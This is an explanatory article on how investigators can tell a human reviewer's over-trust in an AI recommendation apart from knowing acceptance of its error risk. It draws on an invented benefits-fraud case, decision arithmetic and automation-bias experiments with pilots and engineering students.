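# Telling automation bias apart from deliberate risk acceptance in AI incident investigations

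## What is the difference between over-trusting a system and accepting its errors?

In many organisations, a person now has to approve an AI system's recommendations before the organisation acts on them. When a wrong recommendation leads to harm, investigators have to work out why the person approved it. The person may have trusted the system too much, which researchers call automation bias. Or they may have known that the system could be wrong and gone ahead anyway, which risk managers call risk acceptance. The two findings lead to different remedies and put responsibility on different people.

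In an invented case, an analyst at a benefits agency reviews payments that an AI system has flagged as probable fraud. The system flags one claimant because his bank deposits don't match his declared income. The analyst approves the flag, the agency stops the payment, and the claimant misses his rent and loses his flat. The deposits were a loan from his sister, and a letter explaining this was in the file.

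The analyst may have assumed that the system was nearly always right and never opened the letter. Or she may have known that a fair number of flags were wrong, suspected this one, and approved it anyway because she thought stopping fraud was worth some mistakes. The agency's database holds the same entry in both cases, with a case number, a time and the word "approved".

### The terms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as the analyst did. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as she would have done if she had let an unflagged fraudulent claim through. Neither term explains why the person made the error.

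Complacency is a closely related problem in which a person monitors an automated system less than its known reliability and the stakes warrant. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, list three conditions on which most definitions agree. A person is monitoring an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. They also note that some researchers infer complacency only after an error has occurred, which is somewhat circular because the error is then used as evidence of its own cause. Investigators can instead compare how often the person looked with how often they should have looked, but this requires someone to work out the proper rate.

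Over-reliance is a looser term. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, defines it as accepting incorrect AI advice. By that definition, the analyst over-relied whether she trusted the system too much or knowingly accepted the risk of error. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the person first decided correctly and then switched after receiving wrong AI advice. That is closer to a finding about the person, but it requires a record of the first decision, and the analyst saw the flag before forming her own view.

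The other half of the vocabulary comes from risk management. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place. Risk acceptance is a decision, by someone who knows of a risk, to proceed without reducing it further. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", in a vocabulary that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). A note in the same document adds that residual risk can contain unidentified risk, so an organisation can carry a risk that nobody in it has accepted. The US Department of Homeland Security defines risk acceptance more broadly, as an "explicit or implicit decision" not to act on a risk, according to Fraunhofer's *Risk Acceptance* glossary page. Under the US definition, a manager who hears about wrong flags and does nothing has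 arguably accepted them. Under ISO's definition, a reviewer would still need to establish what the manager understood.

### Three questions about the person

To choose between the two explanations, a review needs answers to three questions about a particular person at a particular moment:

1. What did the person believe the error rate to be?
2. Did the person see this case as one that might be wrong?
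3. Did the person have the authority to run that risk?

The error rate that matters to the analyst is the share of flags that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with the share of all claims that the system gets wrong. Suppose the system screens 100,000 claims a month and flags 2,000, that 100 of those flags are wrong, and that it misses no fraud. Then the system is wrong on 5% of flags but only 0.1% of all claims, and a training session could truthfully describe it as 99.9% accurate. An analyst who handles 400 flags a month and applies the 0.1% rate to them will expect a wrong one every two or three months, but she will receive about twenty a month. She cannot have accepted a risk of that size, because she did not know about it.

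Knowing that a system sometimes makes errors does not show that a person accepted the risk of a particular error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 2016 email by Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had been testing the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system. He wrote that he had grown so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and that he knew this was not a recommended use. The email shows that he knew the warning, but not whether he thought, at any of those exits, that the car might be about to make a mistake. Similarly, an analyst can know that one flag in twenty is wrong and still approve a particular flag without considering that it might be wrong.

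As for authority, ISO's term is "risk owner", meaning the person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. Say the agency tells its analysts to refer doubtful flags to a supervisor, and the analyst doubts this one and approves it anyway. She has taken a risk knowingly, but it was not hers to accept on the agency's behalf. If the agency has told analysts to let doubtful flags through when the queue is long, the same click carries out agency policy. (Courts draw related lines, between negligence and recklessness for instance, with tests of their own.)

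### Weak and strong automation bias

People can show automation bias even after reading evidence against the system's output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, *Philosophy & Technology*, 2026) divides automation bias according to what the person did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person never consults it. In strong automation bias, the person knows of it and follows the output anyway. The analyst's bias was weak if she left the letter unopened, and strong if she read it but approved the flag because the system is usually right.

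Both forms require accessible contrary evidence, meaning evidence that the person could have recognised as contradictory with full effort and the expertise the role requires. A letter in the case file meets that standard, but one that takes a week to get from another department's archive probably does not.

For the weak form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated electronic prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice from the system raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

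Their example of the strong form comes from pathology. Twenty-eight experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own assessment. In 38 of those, about 7% of the total, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathology, describes counts of this kind as a more precise measure of automation bias because they exclude other errors of reasoning. But in the other 29 cases, 43% of the switches, adopting the AI's figure improved the estimate, so deferring to the system was not obviously foolish.

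A reviewer of the article raised roughly this objection. The experiment did not control for how confident the experts were, so some may have deferred rationally because they had reasonable doubts about their own estimates. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that over-trust depends on how far reliance exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, and that self-doubt does not change that performance. They also cite a trust game in which players first judged for themselves whether a partner would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. This is better evidence than the pathology study that the label itself can lead people to act against their own judgement, although playing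 a game with strangers is very different from assessing a tissue sample.

Their other reply uses a hypothetical loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but rates his confidence at 2 out of 4. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contain too few people with gig-economy incomes, but he defers to it and writes down that it has generally predicted well. They call him biased because he knew of limits in the system that gave him good reason not to trust it in this case.

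Judged by the three questions, this officer looks much like someone accepting a risk. He knew that the system had a weakness and that the applicant was the sort of person it affected, and he presumably had authority over the loan. Strong automation bias is the closest to deliberate acceptance because the person has seen the evidence and goes ahead anyway, so ignorance can't explain the decision. The remaining difference is what the person believed about the case. The officer over-trusted the system if he thought "the score is probably right", but accepted an error if he thought "the score may well be wrong, and we can live with turning away a good customer". We can't tell from the example which of these he thought. His written reason suggests over-trust, but people often write down the reason that sounds best.

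### When it was neither

A review that considers only these two explanations will force some cases into the wrong one.

Sometimes relying on the system was reasonable, even though the outcome was bad. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count an error as automation bias if no contrary evidence was available, and they allow that deference can be rational where a system clearly outperforms people at a task they cannot check. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises the point by comparing the human's results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose the analyst's file had contained no letter or anything else to distinguish this flag from the others. If 5% of flags are wrong, approving it is the better choice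 unless wrongly stopping a payment is more than nineteen times as bad as paying a fraudulent claim (0.95 divided by 0.05). It may well be that bad if a mistake means someone loses their home, but then the fault lies in a policy of stopping payments on a flag alone, and hardly in the analyst's judgement.

An error is not automation bias if an unreasonable workload left the person no real chance to check, even where contrary evidence existed. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this to Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to list potential targets in Gaza. *+972 Magazine* reported that analysts gave some of its targets only a few seconds each. Jovchevski and colleagues reject others' description of this as automation bias to the extent that the analysts lacked time to verify a target or to act on what they found. They call it wrongful use or malicious misuse instead.

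Gradual drift is harder to spot because there may be no single decision to examine. An analyst might open every file in January, half of them by April, and only those that look odd by summer. An abstract published by IAPSAM, an association for probabilistic safety assessment, describes this danger in slow, document-heavy regulatory work, where habituation and fading skills can make over-reliance an institution's normal practice. Drift also undermines earlier decisions to accept risk. Under ISO's vocabulary, accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. If someone accepted a risk in January on the understanding that analysts read the files, the agency is running a different risk by August.

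Other people follow a system they do not much trust because departing from it would expose them to blame. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. Such people may well know that the output could be wrong, but they are managing the danger to themselves, largely because of the institution's incentives.

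### Operator, approver and organisation

Investigators also have to put the questions to more than one person. The operator is the person who receives the AI output and acts on it or passes it on, in this case the analyst. The approver is the person with authority to put the system into use or sign off its results, such as the head of the agency's fraud unit. The organisation sets the staffing, targets and training that both work under. Kahn and colleagues similarly trace automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation.

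The same incident can involve both risk acceptance and over-trust, at different levels of an organisation. For example, the head of a fraud unit might see a trial in which 5% of flags were wrong, which would mean 100 wrong flags a month out of 2,000. She assumes that analysts will catch four in five, judges 20 wrongly stopped payments a month to be tolerable, and signs off on the system. Nobody tells the analysts about the 5%, and they hear only that the system is very accurate. They catch one wrong flag in five, so 80 a month get through, four times the number she accepted. The head of the unit accepted a risk, while the analysts over-trusted the system. Her estimate of the residual risk depended on checks that the analysts had largely stopped doing, partly because they had never seen the error rate.

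The British Post Office scandal is a partly similar case, though its accounting system was not AI. Kahn and colleagues count 736 sub-postmasters whom the Post Office wrongly prosecuted based on faulty accounts. They attribute this partly to automation bias, since users accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, but they also quote a researcher who blamed a "gross failure of management".

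The company that built the system may already have accepted some of its risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that there is no established way to validate the risk acceptance decisions that developers of general-purpose AI make before release. An agency that buys such a system may therefore inherit a risk that the developer accepted and no outsider checked.

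Where the operator over-trusted the system, the usual remedies are retraining and interface changes, but retraining alone is a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer building contrary evidence into the display, which in the analyst's case would put the sister's letter on the screen beside the flag. That should help an analyst who would not otherwise have opened the letter, but may do less for one who had read it and trusted the flag over it.

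If the approver knowingly accepted the errors, someone has to reopen the approval and ask whether the estimate was sound, whether she had the authority to sign, and whether the system should stay in use. Training the analysts better would not resolve those questions, because even if they caught four in five wrong flags, as she had assumed, the agency would still wrongly stop twenty payments a month.

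## Why can the outcome alone not show which it was?

The analyst at the benefits agency has to decide whether to open the file before approving a flag. When a wrong flag gets through and a claimant loses his flat, a reviewer learns how that decision turned out. But very different beliefs on the analyst's part can lead to the same bad result, and even a sound decision can lead to it.

### When is a check worth making?

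Opening a file takes time and most flags are right, so an analyst who opened every file might waste much of her day. A check is worth making when

error rate × chance that the check catches the error × harm > cost of the check

The error rate here is the share of flags that are wrong. The harm is the damage from acting on a wrong flag, measured in the same units as the cost.

Suppose a check takes effort equivalent to 10 units of harm and catches 80% of wrong flags. If 10% of flags are wrong, a check has an 8% chance of preventing a harm (0.10 × 0.80), so it is worth making once the harm exceeds 125 units (10 ÷ 0.08). An analyst who believes that only 1% of flags are wrong will put that chance at 0.8% and won't check until the harm exceeds 1,250 units. When the harm is between 125 and 1,250 units, she will skip checks she ought to make, although her only mistake is her estimate of how many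 flags are wrong.

Now suppose that wrongly stopping a payment does 500 units of harm. A check prevents 40 units of harm on average, with a burden equal to 10 units. An analyst with miscalibrated trust in the system might believe the 1% figure and skip the check because she expects it to prevent only 4 units. She might also know the true rate and choose to run a risk that was worth reducing.

Analysts don't do these sums in practice. But Innes-Jones points out in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents* (2012) that people act on the risk they perceive, which can be far from the actual risk. An analyst might also have considered things other than the error rate. The table shows four analysts who all skip the check when the harm is 500 units and 10% of flags are wrong.

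| What the analyst believed | Saving she expected from a check | Cost of a check to her | Why she skipped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of flags are wrong; checks catch 80% | 4 | 10 | She over-trusted the system |
| 10% are wrong; checks catch 80% | 40 | 10 | She knowingly took the risk |
| 10% are wrong; checks catch 15% | 7.5 | 10 | She knew the risk but thought checking was nearly useless |
| 10% are wrong; checks catch 80% | 40 | 50, because of a long queue | She knew the risk but was too short of time to reduce it |

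All four analysts in the table let wrong flags through at the same 10% rate, so a wrong approval is no evidence for any one of their reasons over another. It is some evidence about whether the analyst checked. Someone who checks every file lets a wrong flag through on 2% of all flags, compared with 10% for someone who checks none. If the two handle equal numbers of flags, a wrong approval is five times as likely to come from the person who never checks.

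A reviewer can't safely assume that anyone who skipped a check thought the system nearly perfect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants ran a simulated warehouse with an automated aid. The researchers told some participants that the aid was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% came closer to the truth. So people with the same experience of a system can hold different beliefs about it, depending on what they heard at the start, and they often think it less reliable than it is.

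People who distrust a system don't always check it. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on trust and behaviour and found no one-to-one match between them. Some people report high trust in a system but then do the task by hand, while others report low trust but still rely on a poor system, particularly when they are busy. So if the analyst said in an interview that she never trusted the flags, investigators still wouldn't know why she approved this one.

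### How much checking was due?

Suppose the reviewer establishes that the analyst never opened the file. In *Attention and Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) argued against inferring complacency from this kind of evidence. They were writing about operators who monitor automated equipment. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, and a fault can come and go on one while she is properly looking at another. Even an operator who divides her attention in the best possible way will miss some faults, so a missed fault alone doesn't show that she looked less often than she should have.

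The same argument applies to a caseload. Say the analyst receives 400 flags a month, of which 40 are wrong, and has time to check 240. She can't tell from her screen which flags are doubtful, so her 240 checks cover about 24 of the wrong ones. She catches 80% of those, or about 19, and approves the other 21. So even an analyst who used every available hour would approve more than half of the wrong flags, and a reviewer would find that she hadn't opened the file for most of those.

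If records show that she checked 240 files that month, the unopened file is no sign of complacency, but if she checked only 90, complacency is a plausible explanation. At 500 units of harm, all 400 flags were worth checking, so the 160 she had no time for are a staffing problem. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki making a similar point about equipment: behaviour that investigators call complacent "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

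Working out a standard of this kind can change how a well-known result is interpreted. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) built one for a flight simulation in which participants handled several tasks at once, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, found the one with the lowest penalty, and applied the model to experimental data from an earlier report. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than the others did. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this improvement did not fit a finding of complacency.

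The improvement is mainly evidence against the idea that long experience with a reliable system had made those participants complacent, since in that case they should have got worse. It doesn't prove that they ever monitored enough.

In the same model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Under the checking rule, a lower error rate always weakens the case for a check, but the decision to check can stay the same if the harm is large enough. If the harm is 2,000 units, for example, a check is worth making whether 10% or 1% of flags are wrong. A reviewer judging how much checking was due therefore has to state the harm and the cost of a check as well as the error rate.

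### Relying too often, or on the wrong cases

An analyst can follow a system about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance at the wrong rate separately from reliance in the wrong cases. They look only at cases where the person's first judgement differs from the system's recommendation, and define the reliance level as the share of those cases in which the person goes with the system. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

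The analyst and the system might disagree on 100 flags, with the system right on 60 and the analyst right on 40. This example assumes for simplicity that the files contain enough to tell who is right each time, so an ideal decision-maker would follow the system on those 60 flags and get all 100 right. The analyst follows the system on 70 flags, and it is right on 45 of them. She keeps to her own view on the other 30 and is right on 15. She makes 60 correct decisions, the same number as if she had followed the system every time.

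Guo and colleagues' method explains the analyst's 40 errors by comparing her with an ideal decision-maker who also has to follow the system 70 times. That decision-maker would follow it on the 60 flags where it was right and on 10 where it was wrong, and so would get 90 right. Following the system too often therefore explains only 10 of the analyst's 40 errors. The other 30 come from following it on the wrong flags.

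In their notation, R is the ideal score (100), Rᵐ is the ideal score at the person's own reliance level (90), and B is the person's actual score (60). They divide each loss by Δ, the gap between R and the score of the better of two simple policies (always following the system or always following one's own judgement). Here the better policy scores 60, so Δ is 100 − 60 = 40.

- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%
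- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Bansal and colleagues had run an experiment in which people answered questions from a US law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers hadn't improved the results, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this cost them very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. (For the main analysis, the ideal score was an upper bound that can overstate what anyone could have achieved. A more conservative estimate led to the same conclusions.)

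They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw the AI's verdict with a heatmap of the words behind it, and others saw the verdict with the AI's accuracy. The reliance loss was similar in both groups, but the discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the AI's accuracy. Knowing how accurate the AI was seems to have helped people decide when to follow it.

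The split helps investigators most in choosing a remedy. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge a system's accuracy may need to see its track record. Those who know its accuracy and still choose badly may lack the motivation to study the case, so they might benefit more from better incentives or a design that makes them think before answering.

The method has two drawbacks for a reviewer. First, it needs the person's own initial judgement. Laboratory studies usually collect this (20 of the 22 in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* collected decisions in more than one step), but the benefits agency does not. Second, it scores a run of decisions without showing the reason for any of them. An analyst who approved flags almost at random because she believed they were all correct could get the same score as one who did so because she had stopped caring.

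### What the outcome does to the reviewer

Knowing that harm followed also affects how reviewers judge the decision. *Perspectives on Human Error* gives an early example from military aviation, where accident investigations had concluded by 1947 that pilot error caused the crashes. The pilot seemed the obvious cause because investigators could show that the aircraft was flyable, other pilots flew the type safely, and the pilot had the necessary information in front of him. Fitts and Jones then studied pilots at work and found that the instruments and controls systematically led them into mistakes.

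Psychologists have since separated two effects of knowing the outcome. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* with a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. He asked readers how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those he had told that the British won gave it about 57%. He told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they also gave a higher chance to the ending they had heard. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts readers considered relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the result, and the bias remained.

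A much smaller shift could change the verdict on the analyst. At 500 units of harm, a check breaks even when 2.5% of flags are wrong. If a reviewer would have put the risk at 2% before the event but puts it at 5% afterwards, the reviewer will now judge the analyst careless rather than sensible, despite having learned nothing new about her. The same distortion can affect how the reviewer sees the sister's letter. It may have been one of thirty documents in the file, but after the eviction it seems impossible to miss, which makes it easy to conclude that the analyst must have known.

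Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the odds are not in dispute. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies that tested for it in undergraduates. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but it killed 8% of patients. Participants judged decisions like this one more favorably when the patient survived than when he died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Participants who were asked said that the outcome should not affect their judgments, but it still did.

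Professional reviewers also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was made permanent and rose by 28 points when it was made temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

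It is sometimes reasonable to learn from an outcome. If a reviewer doesn't know whether the analyst opened the file, a wrong approval is fair evidence that she didn't, as the five-to-one figure above shows. Baron and Hershey's participants couldn't justify using the outcome this way, because they had all the relevant information that the physician had. The anaesthetists' task was closer to an AI incident review, and in that task the severity of an injury was a poor guide to the quality of the care before it. An agency could reduce the problem by giving reviewers a batch of approvals, only some of which led to harm, and asking how much checking each one called for before telling them what happened.

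### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel think investigators should be wary of using the word "complacency" at all. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they use it as their main example of a concept that sounds scientific but isn't. They argue that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people stretch them to situations they were never meant for.

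Examples of the relabelling include overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a "low index of suspicion", which SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, lists among the terms that stand in for complacency. According to the site, looking for self-satisfaction in an air traffic controller's behaviour is no more convincing than looking for complacency, because neither term comes with an explanation of how the state arises or why it makes people less vigilant. Innes-Jones's example of stretching is calling a builder complacent for not wearing a hard hat, when most of the research concerned people monitoring automated systems.

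Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, defending those three concepts, which Dekker and his co-authors had also called folk models. They argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and that the concepts lead to predictions that could turn out false. Parasuraman's later review with Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, makes such a prediction about complacency, saying that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

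Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint would apply in full to a report that the analyst approved a wrong flag because she was complacent, if the only proof offered were the wrong approval. Nothing she could have said or done would have counted against that finding. The complaint would not apply to a report that she had time to check 240 files but checked 90, and that she checked fewer whenever other work piled up. Records could contradict either part of that account. If she checked just as little on quiet days, competition for her attention was not the reason. Bagheri and Jamieson's reanalysis is further evidence that a claim of complacency can fail a test once someone has set a standard, which answers the charge that such claims are immune to evidence.

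The reply is more convincing if complacency means a pattern of behaviour than if it means the cause of that behaviour. One analyst might check 90 files because she thinks the flags are nearly always right, and another might check 90 because she has decided that some wrongly stopped payments are tolerable. Both would have the same shortfall.

Innes-Jones proposes asking instead whether the person did not perceive the risk, or perceived it and found it tolerable. This is very close to the difference between over-trust and risk acceptance. She cites research in which people's misjudgement of risk predicted risky behaviour better than their tolerance for risk did. That may be a reason to look for a mistaken belief first, though it can't settle an individual case.

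Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch took up her approach in a study of track workers, according to Aerossurance. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in the accidents and incidents it examined back to 2005, but it appeared in 75% of them, so the label does little to distinguish one case from another.

One of the recent near misses in the study happened near Doncaster in May 2015. The whole team agreed that complacency had been a factor. The report also recorded that they had walked back from the site earlier that day with trains still running, and because nothing had happened, they assumed it would be fine to do the same after lunch. This is more useful because it is evidence of what they believed and why. The investigators recommended that Network Rail review how it develops risk perception in staff who lead work on the track, which makes sense for a team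 that misjudged the danger. Such a review would probably do less for a team that understood the danger and walked back anyway to save time.

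## What does over-trust look like when every action is recorded?

The benefits agency knows only that its analyst approved a wrong flag. Researchers who study automation bias in a laboratory choose which advice will be wrong, make the evidence against it available, and can record everything a participant opens before deciding. If over-trust leaves a distinctive trace, these experiments should reveal it. Some traces are clear, but the researchers also found people who followed wrong advice after opening all the evidence against it, and people who remembered evidence that had never existed.

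### Pilots who remembered cues that were not there

Much of the early work took place in flight simulators. In one simulation from 1992, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that wasn't on fire, although other cockpit instruments contradicted this advice. Three-quarters of these pilots shut the engine down, compared with a quarter of those who used a paper checklist.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots who were used to flying with electronic displays. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed, and at one point a message falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots shut the engine down but said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to justify doing so. They apparently did not notice that they were breaking a rule they knew.

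Their memories may help to explain this. When the pilots described how they made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been present. If a pilot believes a message alone isn't enough and has just shut down an engine, he can make sense of his action by recalling some other sign of fire.

An investigator who believed such a pilot would conclude that he had checked the message and found support for it, and so would find neither over-trust nor risk acceptance. That finding would be wrong even though the pilot was not lying. The benefits analyst could make the same mistake if she told a reviewer that she had looked through the file and found nothing to explain the deposits. Hindsight bias might distort her memory in the other direction. Once she knows that the claimant lost his flat, she may recall a doubt she never had, and so appear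 to have accepted a risk she had not noticed. Even after a careful interview, a board needs a record of what was on the screen to compare with the operator's answers.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. So a line in the agency's manual that makes analysts responsible for every approval is poor evidence that they checked.

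### Comparing what people checked with what they needed to check

In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Participants could check each diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and flow rates. To set a standard for how much checking was due, the researchers worked out which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis. They then calculated the share of those readings that each participant had opened. Someone who opened three of four would score 75%.

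About 21% of participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis, as did 75% in a related one. Most of them had not fully checked it. People who had never seen the aid fail during training checked less than those who had.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the same measure with 56 engineering students. After a day of training, 14 diagnosed faults alone and 42 had help from an automated aid. The researchers told the 42 that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, and the simulator logged every click. The students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random.

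The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed. Of the 14 who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the task was not too hard.

According to the click records, only 7 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. By this measure, the students who followed it had checked about as thoroughly as those who caught the error.

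Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. But the students who caught it may have slowed down because they had already noticed something was wrong, in which case the slower pace doesn't explain why they noticed. The groups also didn't differ while the aid was giving correct diagnoses. Similarly, a reviewer who compared the analyst's earlier work with her colleagues' might find nothing unusual in it.

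Over the three blocks of work with the aid, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they continued to open about 93.5% of the essential ones. Someone who only counted clicks would have seen a steady decline and might have called it complacency, when the students had mostly stopped doing checks they didn't need. An analyst who opens fewer documents per file in summer than in January may similarly have learned which ones matter.

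The students were also more likely to leave out checks that took more work. They opened 97.6% of what they needed for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, where they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid would carry out the whole repair tended to open the readings for the most complex faults but skip the adjustments. Their checking would have seemed adequate to anyone who didn't know that this last step distinguished two possible faults.

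### Looking without taking in

The 11 students who opened all the evidence might have understood it and still trusted the aid over it, or they might have looked at the numbers without taking them in. The difference matters to a reviewer because only a student who understood the evidence could have knowingly accepted the risk.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this with 88 engineering students on the same simulator. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and the program stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to each other. They could compare the answers with the log.

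| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had skipped necessary evidence | Had opened all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

Of the five students in the second experiment who had opened everything, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when the reading had been much too low. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students kept up the routine of checking but stopped paying attention to the results.

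Four people is a very small sample, and failing to recall a reading is not quite the same as never having noticed it. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. The contrast is striking, but the 77 had just acted on the contradiction, so they had more reason to remember it. The three wrong answers about the nitrogen flow are stronger evidence, because those students did more than fail to recall the reading. Immediately after the task, they reported evidence that agreed with what they had done, as the pilots had.

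These students fit neither the weak nor the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, because they consulted the evidence but didn't learn what it showed. If the agency's log shows that the analyst had the sister's letter open for 40 seconds, she may have weighed it and approved the flag anyway, or opened it out of habit and absorbed nothing. Asking her what the letter said could help, but only if she hasn't seen the file since. The students were questioned immediately, but an analyst might not be questioned until a claimant complains weeks later.

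The fifth student knew about all the contradictory readings and followed the diagnosis anyway. He is the only one of the 11 who might have accepted a risk. He could not give a clear reason, and the researchers could not determine one, even with a full record of his clicks and an interview within minutes.

Reichenbach and colleagues found that the students' earlier experience with the aid was a more useful clue. Half of them had seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, six had seen five correct ones beforehand and five had seen twenty.

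The early failure also affected trust and checking differently. Among students in the longer session, those who had seen the aid fail at the start rated it less trustworthy. Their ratings slowly recovered, but they kept opening about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among those who had not seen a failure.

A reviewer should find out whether the analyst had ever learned that one of her approvals was wrong. The claimants complain to another department, so even if 5% of the flags she handles are wrong, she could go years without discovering one, and the system would seem to her never to fail.

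### What did people believe about the error rate?

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka found that people can follow a system's wrong advice even when they think the system is worse than it is.

In the first study, 80 undergraduates kept a moving target centred on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond. It failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka told the students that the aid could make mistakes. She also told them that the gauges and map were always accurate, and everyone with the aid remembered this.

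Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

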